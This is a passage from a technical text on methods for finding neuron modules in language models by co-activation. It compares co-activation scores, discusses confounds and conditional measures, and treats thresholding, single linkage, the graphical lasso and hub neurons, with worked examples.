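A co-activation measure also has to handle strongly negative activations. One option, which Shabalin and Piotrowski use, is to count the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units. This doubles the number of nodes and roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Negative correlations are harder to interpret because they can arise in two ways. In the eight-token table, neurons 4 and 5 have a correlation of −0.85 because neuron 4 is strongly negative on the numbers while neuron 5 is strongly positive. Neurons 1 and 3 have a correlation of −0.41 because each is quiet when the other is active. Zheng and colleagues use absolute values to measure the strength of a connection, which would link both pairs. Linking neurons 4 and 5 fits the idea of co-activation, but linking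 neurons 1 and 3 contradicts it.

Links between units that fire together less often than chance would predict can still be worth keeping. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features often divide up concepts whose values are continuous, such as temperature, or cyclic, such as the days of the week, with each feature covering part of the range. These features belong together but may rarely fire together, so the researchers group features by the strength of their association, whatever its sign. This works less well for rare units. Two neurons that each fire on one token in a thousand, and never together, have a binarized correlation of −0.001, which is too weak to pass any practical threshold.

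### Scoring binarized neurons

Suppose a sample contains N = 1,000,000 tokens. Neurons A and B each fire on 200,000 of them and fire together on 41,000. If they fired independently, we would expect them to fire together on n_A × n_B / N = 40,000 tokens, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of tokens on which each neuron fires. The overlap is 2.5% above chance. Neurons C and D each fire on 1,000 tokens and fire together on 200, when we would expect only one by chance. A useful score should be far higher for C and D than for A and B.

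The raw count n_AB does the opposite, with 41,000 against 200. Applied to tokens, the Jaccard index that Han and colleagues used to compare lists of neurons is

Jaccard = n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB)

The Jaccard index is about 0.11 for both pairs. It does not correct for the overlap expected by chance, which is large for neurons that activate often.

The phi coefficient does take account of it:

φ = (N × n_AB − n_A × n_B) / √( n_A (N − n_A) × n_B (N − n_B) )

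This is the Pearson correlation of two lists of zeros and ones. It is 0.006 for A and B, and 0.20 for C and D.

A z-score compares the excess over chance with the size of the fluctuations that chance would produce:

z = (n_AB − n_A × n_B / N) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shared count if the two neurons kept their totals but fired independently:

σ = √( n_A × n_B × (N − n_A) × (N − n_B) / (N² (N − 1)) )

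For A and B, σ is 160, so z is 1,000 / 160, or about 6. For C and D, σ is about 1 and z is about 199.

With this σ and a large sample, z is almost exactly φ × √N, so phi and z rank pairs in the same order on a single sample. But with ten times as many tokens and the same firing rates, the z-score of A and B would exceed 19, while phi would still be 0.006. A high z-score means that an association is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the association may still be very weak. A fixed z-score threshold therefore admits weaker associations as the sample grows. Treating every token as an independent observation also inflates z, since neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style.

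Scores that correct for chance become unreliable when the expected count is tiny. Suppose two neurons are each active on 100 prompts out of ten million. The expected overlap is 0.001 prompts, so a single shared prompt gives a z-score of about 32. Shilov and colleagues weight their links by a z-score of this kind, but also require a pair to share at least five prompts. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons from the communities because these ranked among the most important in their layers on more than 20% of prompts.

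Another hypothetical neuron, E, fires on 1,000 tokens, all of them among the 200,000 on which A fires. The table compares several scores on the three pairs. In the formulas, n₀ is the number of tokens on which neither neuron in a pair fires.

| Score | Formula | A and B | C and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | n_AB | 41,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Jaccard index | n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
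| Overlap coefficient | n_AB / min(n_A, n_B) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | (n_AB + n₀) / N | 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Pointwise mutual information | ln( N × n_AB / (n_A × n_B) ) | 0.02 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Phi coefficient | as above | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| z-score | as above | 6 | 199 | 63 |

Simple matching is the least suitable score for neurons that fire rarely, because it counts two neurons as agreeing whenever both are silent. C and D would score 0.998 even if they never fired together. The overlap coefficient for A and E is a perfect 1. Their phi is 0.06, the highest value possible for two neurons with such different firing rates. Whether to link them depends on what a module is supposed to be. E might be a specialized neuron that always fires with A, or A might be so general that it fires alongside many specialized neurons. Linking A to each of those neurons would join them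 all into one component.

These disagreements disappear if a researcher sets the cutoffs so that every neuron fires equally often. All the scores in the table then depend only on the number of shared tokens, and they rank the pairs identically. The drawback is that neurons with broad and narrow roles must have the same firing rate.

Li and colleagues compared five co-activation scores: Jaccard, Dice (a close relative of Jaccard), overlap, simple matching, and phi. They grouped SAE features using each score and checked how well the groups matched the features' directions in activation space. Phi gave the best match, although every score produced a group for code and mathematics. This is some evidence for phi, but features can point in similar directions without working together.

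### When something else causes the link

Correcting for popularity doesn't remove every misleading link. C and D could have a phi of 0.20 merely because both tend to fire at the start of a text. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 texts, and therefore 1,000 first tokens. C fires on 500 of these and D on 400, so by chance they would share about 500 × 400 / 1,000 = 200 of them. Among the other 999,000 tokens, C fires on 500 and D on 600, so by chance they would share about 0.3. The two neurons actually share 200 tokens, about what we would expect if their only connection were a tendency to fire on first tokens.

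The general method is to divide the tokens into groups g, calculate the expected overlap within each group, and add up the results:

expected overlap = Σ n_A,g × n_B,g / N_g

The groups can be positions, types of text or individual tokens. Individual tokens matter because a few very common words and punctuation marks make up a large part of any sample. If one neuron responds to "the" because a noun is coming and another responds to it because it is a short word, every "the" adds to their co-activation score.

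Controlling for the token can also erase real modules. Suppose the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel all fire on every "an" and nowhere else. Their overlap among "an" tokens is then no greater than expected, so all the links between them disappear. A researcher who controls for the token will find only modules that respond to something beyond the current word.

Two neurons can also be linked because they share an upstream input. If they read the same direction in the residual stream, they will fire together regardless of what each writes back. Xu warns that attention heads may co-activate because they share an input, a preference for certain positions or, in a mixture-of-experts model, a routing pattern. To control for routing in the mixture-of-experts model, Xu sorted the examples by routing pattern and analysed each group separately. This method requires the researcher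 to identify and measure the common cause.

Conditional measures use the other neurons in the graph to control for causes that nobody has named. The simplest is partial correlation. For neurons 1 and 2 and a possible common cause 3, it is

r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √( (1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²) )

If neurons 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.6 with neuron 3, and 0.36 with each other, the numerator of their partial correlation is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0. Neuron 3 accounts for their whole association, so they are no longer linked. To control for all the other neurons at once, a researcher inverts the covariance matrix to obtain the precision matrix Ω. The partial correlation of neurons i and j is then −Ωᵢⱼ / √(Ωᵢᵢ × Ωⱼⱼ).

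For activations with a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero means that two neurons are independent once we know the activity of all the others. Bhalla and colleagues point out that SAE features are nowhere near normally distributed, since they are mostly zero and never negative. They therefore binarize the features and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if unit i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity s the probability

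p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ + Σ hᵢ × sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs and the second over single units. The field hᵢ absorbs how often unit i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct association between i and j, and it is zero when the two are independent given all the other units. If A and B were the only neurons in the model, their coupling would be 0.01, while C and D on their own would have a coupling of 1.4.

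Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of activity, which is infeasible for more than a few dozen units. Both Xu and Bhalla and colleagues use an approximation called pseudolikelihood. Xu's version predicts each unit from all the others by logistic regression, where the log-odds that unit i is active are 2 × (hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ × sⱼ). This gives two estimates of each pair's coupling, one from each unit's regression, and Xu averages them.

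It isn't clear that Ising couplings are worth the extra effort. Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores on nine SAE features, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Pearson correlation and the similarity of the features' directions failed to separate the three concepts. Ising couplings separated them well, but so did a much simpler score, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Nine hand-picked features are far too few to settle which score would work best for thousands.

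Conditional measures weaken the links within a module as it becomes larger and more redundant. This matters particularly for parcellation, because a threshold could then break the module up entirely. Suppose a module consists of k neurons that all follow the same signal, each with some noise, so that every pair has a correlation of r. The partial correlation of any two, given the rest of the module, is r / (1 + (k − 2) × r). With r = 0.5, it is 0.5 for a module of two neurons, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. Conditional measures also cannot remove the effect of a cause outside the graph, such as an attention head.

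### Similar inputs and similar effects

All these scores compare when neurons respond, without measuring how they affect the model's output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether grouping neurons by when they respond gives the same groups as grouping them by their effect on the output. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy.

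They scored each pair of neurons in a layer in four ways. Two of the measures are upstream, meaning they depend on how the input drives the neurons, and two are downstream, meaning they depend on how the neurons affect the output. Each score is the absolute value of an average over test images. In the table, hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, x is the image, y is the network's output and L is its error.

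| Measure | Type | Quantity averaged over images |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ) × (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | (∂hᵢ/∂x) · (∂hⱼ/∂x) |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) |
| Error curvature | Downstream | ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

Each measure also had a normalised version, Sᵢⱼ / √(Sᵢᵢ × Sⱼⱼ), which made eight measures in all. For covariance, the normalised version is the absolute Pearson correlation. The researchers then used each measure to divide every layer into groups of neurons, with strong similarity within groups and weak similarity between them.

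They had expected the measures to agree broadly, but the upstream measures produced groups that had little in common with those from the downstream measures. Agreement was high only within each side, and normalising the scores made little difference. Training did not increase agreement between the two sides in any simple way either. Agreement among the upstream measures emerged only with training, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks and so cannot reflect what the networks learned.

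Co-activation is an upstream measure, but a module is defined as a group of neurons that perform a function together, which is at least partly about their downstream effects. The result therefore suggests that a parcellation can be stable and reproducible and still group neurons with different effects. It comes from tiny digit classifiers, and the gap between upstream and downstream measures may be smaller or larger in language models. Shilov and colleagues' attribution scores combine both kinds of information by multiplying a neuron's activation by its estimated influence on the prediction.

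Dropout made the groups in these networks much more distinct, which Lange and colleagues attribute to redundancy. Neurons in the same group became near-copies of one another, perhaps because this kept the network working when training switched some of them off. A tight cluster of co-active neurons may therefore consist of redundant copies rather than neurons with different roles.

### The cost of scoring every pair

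Correlating all 1.05 × 10¹¹ pairs of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B over a million tokens takes about 10¹⁷ multiplications, which hardware capable of 10¹⁴ a second could finish in under 20 minutes. Storing the scores is harder, because at four bytes each they take up about 420 gigabytes. A researcher can calculate them in blocks and discard the weak ones, but only if she has already chosen the threshold. Conditional measures need far more computation, because every score depends on all the other neurons. An Ising model of a single MLP layer would need 14,336 regressions with 14,335 predictors each, whereas Xu's models covered at most 256 heads.

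Building a separate graph for each layer reduces the number of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B to 3.3 billion, about 3% of the total. Zheng and colleagues worked layer by layer. In Pythia, a family of open language models, their matrices still grew from 0.6 million entries per layer in the smallest model they used to 26 million in the largest. They found that most correlations were close to zero, so for the larger models they kept only the strongest 1–10% of connections.

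The saving has a serious drawback for parcellation, because it rules out any module that spans several layers, such as the group of six "an" neurons.

Shilov and colleagues kept links between layers and reduced the number of neurons instead. For each prompt, they recorded only the five neurons with the highest attribution scores in each of the first 30 layers. This gives 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs per prompt, compared with about 92 billion pairs among all neurons in those layers. The same shortcut would work with activation. A neuron that never reaches the top five gets no links, even if it regularly fires with others at a lower level, so a parcellation would leave it in a group of its own.

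## From thresholded graph to modules: the algorithm and its assumptions

Once every pair of neurons has a co-activation score, the only remaining parameter is the threshold t. The researcher keeps the link between neurons i and j if their score wᵢⱼ is at least t. The modules are the connected components of the resulting graph.

### A worked example

Suppose six neurons, A to F, have the following invented scores. The other eight pairs all score below 0.2.

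| Link | AB | DE | BC | EF | AC | DF | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

One way to find the components is breadth-first search. With t = 0.5, the researcher starts at A and follows its links to B and C. Neither B nor C links to any new neurons, because the threshold has removed the link CD, so A, B and C form the first module. She then picks any neuron that has no module yet, say D, and finds E and F in the same way.

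The other common method, union-find, goes through the links instead. Each neuron starts with its own label. For each link that passes the threshold, the program looks up the labels of the two neurons and, if the labels differ, merges their groups. The order of the links doesn't affect the result, so the program can process each link as soon as the link is scored, without keeping the whole graph in memory. Both methods take far less time than scoring the pairs.

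The result depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Links kept | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | All seven | ABCDEF |
| 0.5 | All except CD | ABC, DEF |
| 0.7 | AB, DE, BC | ABC, DE, F |

At 0.7, F becomes a module of one, although its score with E is 0.66, only just short of the threshold.

### Chaining

At a threshold of 0.4, A and F are in the same module although they hardly ever activate together, like neurons 1 and 3 in the eight-token example. The path between them runs through B, C, D and E, and CD is the only link between the two halves of the graph. Statisticians call this chaining. It happens because membership in a connected component is transitive. If A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C, whatever their score.

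Co-activation is not transitive. If the scores are correlations, and neuron B has a correlation of r with both A and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 2r² − 1. This minimum is 0.28 when r = 0.8, −0.02 when r = 0.7, and −0.68 when r = 0.4. Two links that pass a threshold of 0.4 therefore don't guarantee that the neurons at either end are positively correlated, and longer chains constrain the correlation even less.

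O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in real data. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they grouped SAE features from embeddings of scientific abstracts, where an embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. They counted how often two features were active on the same abstract, divided that count by how often one of them was active at all, and discarded values below 0.1. They then kept only the graph's strongest connections and grouped each general "parent" feature with the more specific "child" features below it. The children tended to occur with their parent but rarely with each other. The median ratio of parent–child to child–child co-occurrence was between 7 and 12 in the astrophysics data, depending on the size of the SAE, and between 1.2 and 3.5 in the computer science data.

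These families differ from the recipe's modules in that their units are features, each observation is a whole abstract instead of a token, and a feature can belong to more than one family. But they show that a group can make sense even if most of its members never occur together. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write one description for each family and use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's features. The median F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was between 0.73 and 0.86. However, the typical family had only five to seven features, with all the children one step from the same parent, whereas the neurons along a path of fifty need not have a common theme.

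A forum post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, describes a graph of SAE features from language that had both small components and one large connected cluster. On manual inspection, the small components were mostly coherent. One contained nine features for possessive pronouns and some context, and another had five for "has been". The post uses a different algorithm to divide the large cluster.

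### The same result from single-linkage clustering

Thresholding the graph and taking its connected components gives the same groups as single-linkage clustering, a much older method. Single linkage starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest link between them. The link between two groups is as strong as the strongest link between an item in one and an item in the other. The steps for the six neurons are as follows.

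| Step | Link that causes the merger | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, 0.80 | AB, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | DE, 0.75 | AB, C, DE, F |
| 3 | BC, 0.71 | ABC, DE, F |
| 4 | EF, 0.66 | ABC, DEF |
| 5 | CD, 0.45 | ABCDEF |

To get the modules for any threshold t, the researcher stops before the first merger whose link scores below t. With t = 0.7, she stops after step 3 and gets the same three modules as before. The two methods always agree. Every merger before the stop used a link of at least t, so such links connect all members of a group. No link between two remaining groups reaches t, because single linkage would already have merged those groups.

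Parcellation therefore has the known weaknesses of single linkage. *A Component Lasso* (2013), a statistics paper, describes single linkage as sometimes unattractive in practice because it can produce "long and stringy clusters" and components of very unequal size.

In single linkage, raising the threshold t deletes links, which can break paths but never create them. A higher threshold can therefore split a module or leave it unchanged, but it cannot merge two modules or move a neuron from one to another. The modules at all thresholds form a tree, with one large group at the root and single neurons at the tips.

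Shilov and colleagues drop links with a z-score below 8, then run the Leiden community-finding algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine. Communities from different settings can partly overlap, so a finer community need not lie inside a coarser one.

### One tree for every threshold

Five of the seven links in the example caused a merger, all except AC and DF, whose ends were already connected by stronger links. These five form a maximum spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the neurons without loops and has the highest possible total score. Deleting the links below t from this tree gives the same modules as deleting all links below t from the full graph.

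For the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the tree has 458,751 links. At 12 bytes each, these take up about 5.5 megabytes, compared with about 420 gigabytes for the scores of all pairs. A researcher can build the tree without storing all the scores at once. She computes them in blocks, adds each block to the tree so far, and discards any link whose ends are already connected by stronger ones. She can then try any number of thresholds on the finished tree. This works only because most of the scores don't affect the connected components. They can affect which groups are dense, so an algorithm that looks for dense groups needs the discarded links.

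Each pair of neurons also has a path score, which is the lowest score on any edge of the tree path between them. A and F have a path score of 0.45, although their direct score is below 0.2. Parcellation in effect uses path scores instead of direct scores, and puts two neurons in the same module if their path score is at least t.

Path scores are stable, in that if no direct score changes by more than 0.01, no path score does either. *Stable network inference in high-dimensional graphical model using single-linkage* (2024) argues for single linkage partly because of this stability. Small changes in the data can greatly alter the trees produced by average linkage, which compares groups by the average link between them, and by complete linkage, which compares them by the weakest link.

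But the modules at a fixed threshold can change even when path scores are stable. With t = 0.46, the six neurons form two modules. If a slightly different text sample raised the score of CD from 0.45 to 0.47, they would form one.

### When the method finds the true modules

Suppose a model really does contain separate modules, and a researcher wants to know whether parcellation would find them. Two conditions have to hold at the chosen threshold:

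1. Each true module holds together through its own links of at least t.
2. No link between neurons in different modules reaches t.

If both conditions hold, the components are exactly the true modules. If the first fails, some module breaks into pieces or is connected only through neurons outside it. If the second fails, a single link between two modules merges them into one component.

To check whether any threshold would work, let h be the highest threshold at which a given module still holds together. This is the weakest link in the module's own maximum spanning tree. Let b be the strongest link between any two modules. A suitable threshold exists only if the lowest h of all the modules is greater than b, and then any t with

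b < t ≤ lowest h

recovers every module. In the example, ABC has h = 0.71, DEF has h = 0.66, and b = 0.45, so any threshold above 0.45 and up to 0.66 works.

If the graph also has a third module, GHI, with internal links of 0.35, no value of t recovers all three modules. Separating ABC from DEF requires t to be above 0.45, which breaks GHI into single neurons. This happens even if GHI has no links to the other six neurons.

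Keeping the modules separate is much harder than keeping each one connected. Suppose the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B formed a thousand modules of about 459 neurons each. A module of that size has about 105,000 internal pairs, but 458 links are enough to connect it if they form a tree. To keep the modules separate, none of the roughly 105 billion pairs between them may reach the threshold. If chance or a shared cause pushed one in a billion of those pairs over it, the resulting 105 or so false links would reduce the thousand modules to roughly 900. At one in a million, about 105,000 false links would almost certainly merge them all into one.

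More data can help with errors that come from having a limited sample. Tan, Witten and Shojaie (2013), in *The cluster graphical lasso for improved estimation of Gaussian graphical models*, studied data in which variables from different groups have a true covariance of exactly zero. They proved that clustering recovers the groups with high probability if every covariance within a group is at least a certain multiple of

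√( ln p / n )

where p is the number of variables and n is the number of observations. The logarithm makes this an encouraging result. With 458,752 neurons and a million tokens, the square root is only about 0.004, so a sample of realistic size could in principle distinguish quite weak modules.

However, the proof assumes that observations are independent draws from a normal distribution, while neighbouring tokens depend on each other and neuron activations are far from normal. It also assumes that the researcher knows how many groups there are. Most importantly, it assumes that neurons in different modules have a covariance of exactly zero, which is unlikely in a real model. If two of them often respond to the same punctuation mark, a larger sample will measure their covariance more precisely but won't remove it. The proof also gives no reason to prefer connected components to average or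 complete linkage, since it covers all three.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what any clustering method ought to satisfy. He considered methods that receive only the distances between items and return a partition. Positive co-activation scores fit this description if a distance is defined as 1/w, so that a high score means a short distance. In terms of scores, his three conditions are:

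- Scale invariance: multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the modules unchanged.
- Richness: every possible partition is the result for some set of scores.
- Consistency: strengthening links within modules and weakening links between them leaves the modules unchanged.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can have richness, consistency and scale invariance all at once. Single linkage with a fixed threshold t has the first two but lacks scale invariance. It has richness because a researcher can get any partition by setting the scores within its groups above t and the others below. It has consistency because links within a module that were at least t stay there when they grow stronger, and links between modules that were below t stay below it when they weaken. It lacks scale invariance because rescaling the scores can change the modules. If every score in the six-neuron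 example fell by half, the highest would be 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 would leave six single neurons.

Unlike phi, raw counts and z-scores grow with the size of the text sample, so a fixed threshold on either can give different modules for the same model.

Keeping a fixed share of the links instead would restore scale invariance, but the theorem implies that another property would fail. In the example, keeping the four strongest links (AB, DE, BC and EF) gives the modules ABC and DEF. If the score of AC then rises from 0.62 to 0.90, AC replaces EF in the top four, and F becomes a module of one. This violates consistency, because strengthening a link inside the first module has split the second.

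The theorem rules out only one combination of properties, though it is sometimes taken to mean that clustering is hopeless. One of those properties, consistency, is also more debatable than it looks. Suppose four neurons have links that all score 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 puts them in one module. If the links within two separate pairs then rise to 0.95, it would be natural to see two modules, but a consistent method still has to return one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject parcellation, and meeting the other two conditions is no evidence for it. Those conditions describe how the output responds to changes in the scores, not whether the modules correspond to anything in the model.

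### The graphical lasso

A second theorem links parcellation to a statistical model. The graphical lasso, introduced under that name by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the graphical lasso*, estimates which variables are directly related once all the others are taken into account. Let S be the covariance matrix of the data. The method looks for the matrix Θ that maximises

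log det Θ − tr(SΘ) − λ Σ |Θᵢⱼ|

Here Θ is an estimate of the inverse covariance matrix, from which the partial correlations can be calculated. The first two terms measure how well Θ fits the data, assuming the data are normally distributed. The last term is a penalty that sets many entries of Θ to exactly zero, and a larger λ produces more zeros. The nonzero entries define a graph that links each pair of variables that are directly related under the model.

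Witten, Friedman and Simon (2011), in *New Insights and Faster Computations for the Graphical Lasso*, and Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, independently discovered that this graph has exactly the same connected components as a much simpler graph, which links i and j whenever |Sᵢⱼ| > λ. Both teams were mainly interested in using this result to speed up fitting, since a program can find the components first and then fit the model to each one separately.

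The proof by Witten and colleagues uses the fact that, at the maximum, every entry of Θ⁻¹ lies within λ of the matching entry of S. If two variables are in different components of Θ, their entry in Θ⁻¹ is zero, so their covariance is at most λ. Conversely, suppose that no covariance between two groups exceeds λ. Then solving the problem separately for each group and setting the rest of Θ to zero satisfies all the conditions for a maximum, so this is the solution.

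The thresholded graph and the graphical lasso's graph must have the same groups, but Mazumder and Hastie point out that the links inside a group can differ. In the earlier example of partial correlation, neurons 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.36 only because each had a correlation of 0.6 with neuron 3. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all three links, while the graphical lasso with λ = 0.3 drops the link between 1 and 2. The three neurons form one module either way, because neuron 3 connects the other two.

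If a researcher uses the graphical lasso to remove indirect links and then takes connected components, she gets the same modules as she would from thresholding ordinary correlations, but with far more computation. This equivalence does not hold for every conditional measure. For instance, thresholding partial correlations from an unpenalised inverse covariance matrix can give different modules.

The theorem does not prove that the modules are conditionally independent. Mazumder and Hastie note that the optimisation makes sense for any valid covariance matrix, whatever the distribution of the data, so the groups still match for neuron activations. However, reading a zero in the inverse covariance matrix as conditional independence requires normally distributed data, and sparse activations are not normally distributed. Two neurons can therefore depend on each other even if their entry in the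 inverse is zero. The penalty also removes weak but genuine relationships. The theorem applies only to the absolute values of covariances and correlations, including phi, and not to the Jaccard index or raw counts.

Tan and colleagues saw the equivalence as a problem for the graphical lasso, because a method that finds its groups by single linkage is also prone to chaining. They suggested choosing the groups with another clustering method, then fitting the model within each group. They compared the two approaches on 100 words from 544 web pages by computer science students, with 158 links in each graph. Their method, using complete linkage, put "office", "fax", "phone" and "mail" in one group. The ordinary graphical lasso produced one large group with too many words to interpret. It also put most of 39 plant genes in a single component, although most of the genes belong to two largely separate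 chemical pathways.

These comparisons are limited evidence about neurons. Tan and colleagues judged the results mainly by whether the groups were easy to interpret, and the data sets were tiny by the standards of a language model. Their own approach also performed poorly on small samples in simulations where they knew the true groups. With 100 variables in two equal groups and only 50 observations, average linkage set to produce two clusters tended to put nearly all the variables in one and just a couple in the other.

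### What the method assumes

Parcellation by thresholding produces modules from any set of scores, including random ones. Reading those modules as working parts of a model requires several assumptions:

- Co-activation signals cooperation. Only an intervention such as ablation can test this.

- One threshold suits every module. A module held together by weak links, such as GHI in the example above, disappears at a threshold that separates stronger ones. Shilov and colleagues ran their algorithm at six settings because they found that no single one was appropriate for every mechanism.

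- Each neuron belongs to one module. If a neuron works in two modules and has a strong link to each, the method does not simply assign it to the wrong one. It merges both modules completely. O'Neill and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing the parent features and running their search again, for three rounds in all, which let them find overlapping families.

- Membership is the same in every context. Each pair gets one score for the whole text sample, even if the two neurons work together only in certain kinds of text. Suppose two neurons each fire on 1% of tokens. They always fire together in French, which makes up 5% of the sample, and independently everywhere else. Their phi coefficient is 1 within the French text but only 0.05 over the whole sample, so most thresholds would remove the link.

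## Choosing the threshold

At a low threshold, nearly all neurons belong to one connected component, called the giant component. At a high threshold, most neurons have no links, so each of these is its own module. A useful parcellation needs a threshold between these extremes, and that range can be very narrow.

### The giant component

Random graphs show how abrupt the change can be. Take n nodes and link each pair with the same probability p, independently of every other pair. A node's degree is its number of links, and the mean degree is c = (n − 1) × p. If we explore the graph from any node, each node we reach leads on average to about c new ones. When c is below 1, the search soon dies out, so all components are tiny. When c is above 1, the search can keep growing, and one component holds a share S of all nodes, where

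S = 1 − e^(−cS)

For the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a mean degree of 1 takes 229,376 links, or about 2 for every million pairs.

Noise alone could supply that many links if the threshold were low enough. Suppose the activations are independent Gaussian noise over T tokens. The correlation of any two neurons then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, give a formula for the threshold that produces a chosen mean degree. Adapted to absolute correlations, it is

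t = Φ⁻¹( 1 − c / (2(n − 1)) ) / √T

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 1, the threshold is about 4.7/√T, or 0.047 for 10,000 tokens. The table shows what happens on either side of it.

| Threshold (10,000 tokens) | Mean degree | Share of neurons in largest component | Share of neurons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0487 | 0.5 | under 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.0472 | 1.1 | 18% | 33% |
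| 0.0465 | 1.5 | 58% | 22% |
| 0.0459 | 2 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.0451 | 3 | 94% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold by less than 0.004 expands the largest component from a few dozen neurons to nearly the whole model. Noise produces components of several hundred neurons only in a narrow range of thresholds, where the mean degree is close to 1. If the chosen threshold falls in that range, components of that size are weak evidence of modules.

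Staying above the band is easy. With a million tokens, the critical value falls to 0.0047, and a threshold of 0.007 would admit fewer than one false link on average among all 105 billion pairs. *Large Scale Correlation Screening* (Hero, 2011) describes the same abrupt rise in the number of correlations that pass as the threshold falls. *Spectral Correlation Hub Screening of Multivariate Time Series* (2014) recommends setting the threshold above the critical value, and calculates that this takes relatively few samples even with ten billion variables.

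### Where the calculation breaks down

Real activations are far from Gaussian, which matters most for neurons that fire rarely. Suppose every neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 tokens, chosen at random. Two neurons then have about a 1% chance of sharing a token, and a single shared token gives them a phi coefficient of 0.10, about twice the supposed noise limit of 0.047. At that threshold, each neuron would have about 4,600 links by chance. Pairs that share two tokens, with a phi of 0.20, are still common enough to create a giant component, so the threshold would have to be above 0.20. More text solves this problem. With a million tokens and the same firing rate, a threshold of 0.008 keeps the mean degree below 1.

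A neuron's activations on nearby tokens are also correlated. If neurons that respond to a topic stay active for about 20 tokens at a time, 10,000 tokens contain only about 500 independent observations. The noise limit then rises from 0.047 to about 0.21.

The links are also not independent. Strong correlations constrain one another, so links tend to form triangles, and extra links inside a group do not enlarge it. In the earlier example, with a thousand modules of about 459 neurons each, linking every pair within each module would give a mean degree of 458 but no giant component. But if we treat each module as a single node, the random-graph result applies to the links between modules, and a giant component appears at about 500 such links. That is about 5 for every billion pairs of neurons, far fewer than the 2 in a million needed when the neurons start out unlinked.

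Links that share a neuron can also all be strong because that neuron generally has high scores. Cantwell and colleagues studied this with a model in which each link's weight combines a random value for the pair with a random value for each of its two nodes. Thresholding these weights produced many triangles and gave a few nodes a very large number of links, although the model contains no communities. They caution that the model does not apply directly to correlation matrices, because it can generate weights that no set of real correlations could have. The result still suggests that highly connected neurons need not indicate modules.

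### Hub neurons

A neuron with far more links than most is called a hub, and a single hub can create a giant component. If one neuron is linked to 100,000 others, they all fall into the same component, even if the graph has no other links and its mean degree is only 0.44.

Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) encountered hubs in *LLM in a flash* while trying to run large models on devices that keep most of the weights in flash memory, which reads large blocks more efficiently than small scattered ones. They planned to store each MLP neuron with its "closest friend", the neuron in the same layer that was most often active with it, so that one read would load both. In OPT-6.7B, neurons and their closest friends were active together at least 95% of the time. For partners a few places further down the ranking, the average was 86%. The plan failed because very active neurons were the closest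 friends of almost all the others, so the device kept reloading them.

Chance could explain much of this, since Alizadeh and colleagues used the raw frequency of co-activation. A score that corrects for chance, such as phi, would remove those chance links, but it would keep the links of a hub whose correlations are real but unspecific. For example, a neuron that responds to all punctuation could correlate with hundreds of neurons that each respond to one way of ending a clause. In a study with enough text, such hubs and other shared causes are therefore more likely than noise to produce a giant component.

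A researcher who uses connected components has to remove hubs before dividing the graph, because each hub merges all its neighbours into one component. Shilov and colleagues removed their 17 "always on" neurons afterwards, which would be too late for parcellation. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a method close to the recipe, but grouped SAE features instead of neurons and linked them only between adjacent layers. Before taking connected components, they discarded every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text. In preliminary experiments, ablating such common features made the model's output incoherent, so a parcellation without hubs may leave out some of the model's most important units.

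Another option is to keep each unit's strongest links, as *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) does for features that occur in the same sentences. This preserves modules with weak links but doesn't necessarily prevent hubs. If a link stays whenever it is among the strongest for either neuron, almost every neuron in OPT-6.7B would keep its link to a very active neuron. Keeping a link only when it is among the strongest for both neurons would prevent this, because only a few of a hub's links can be among its strongest.

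### Fixed scores and fixed densities

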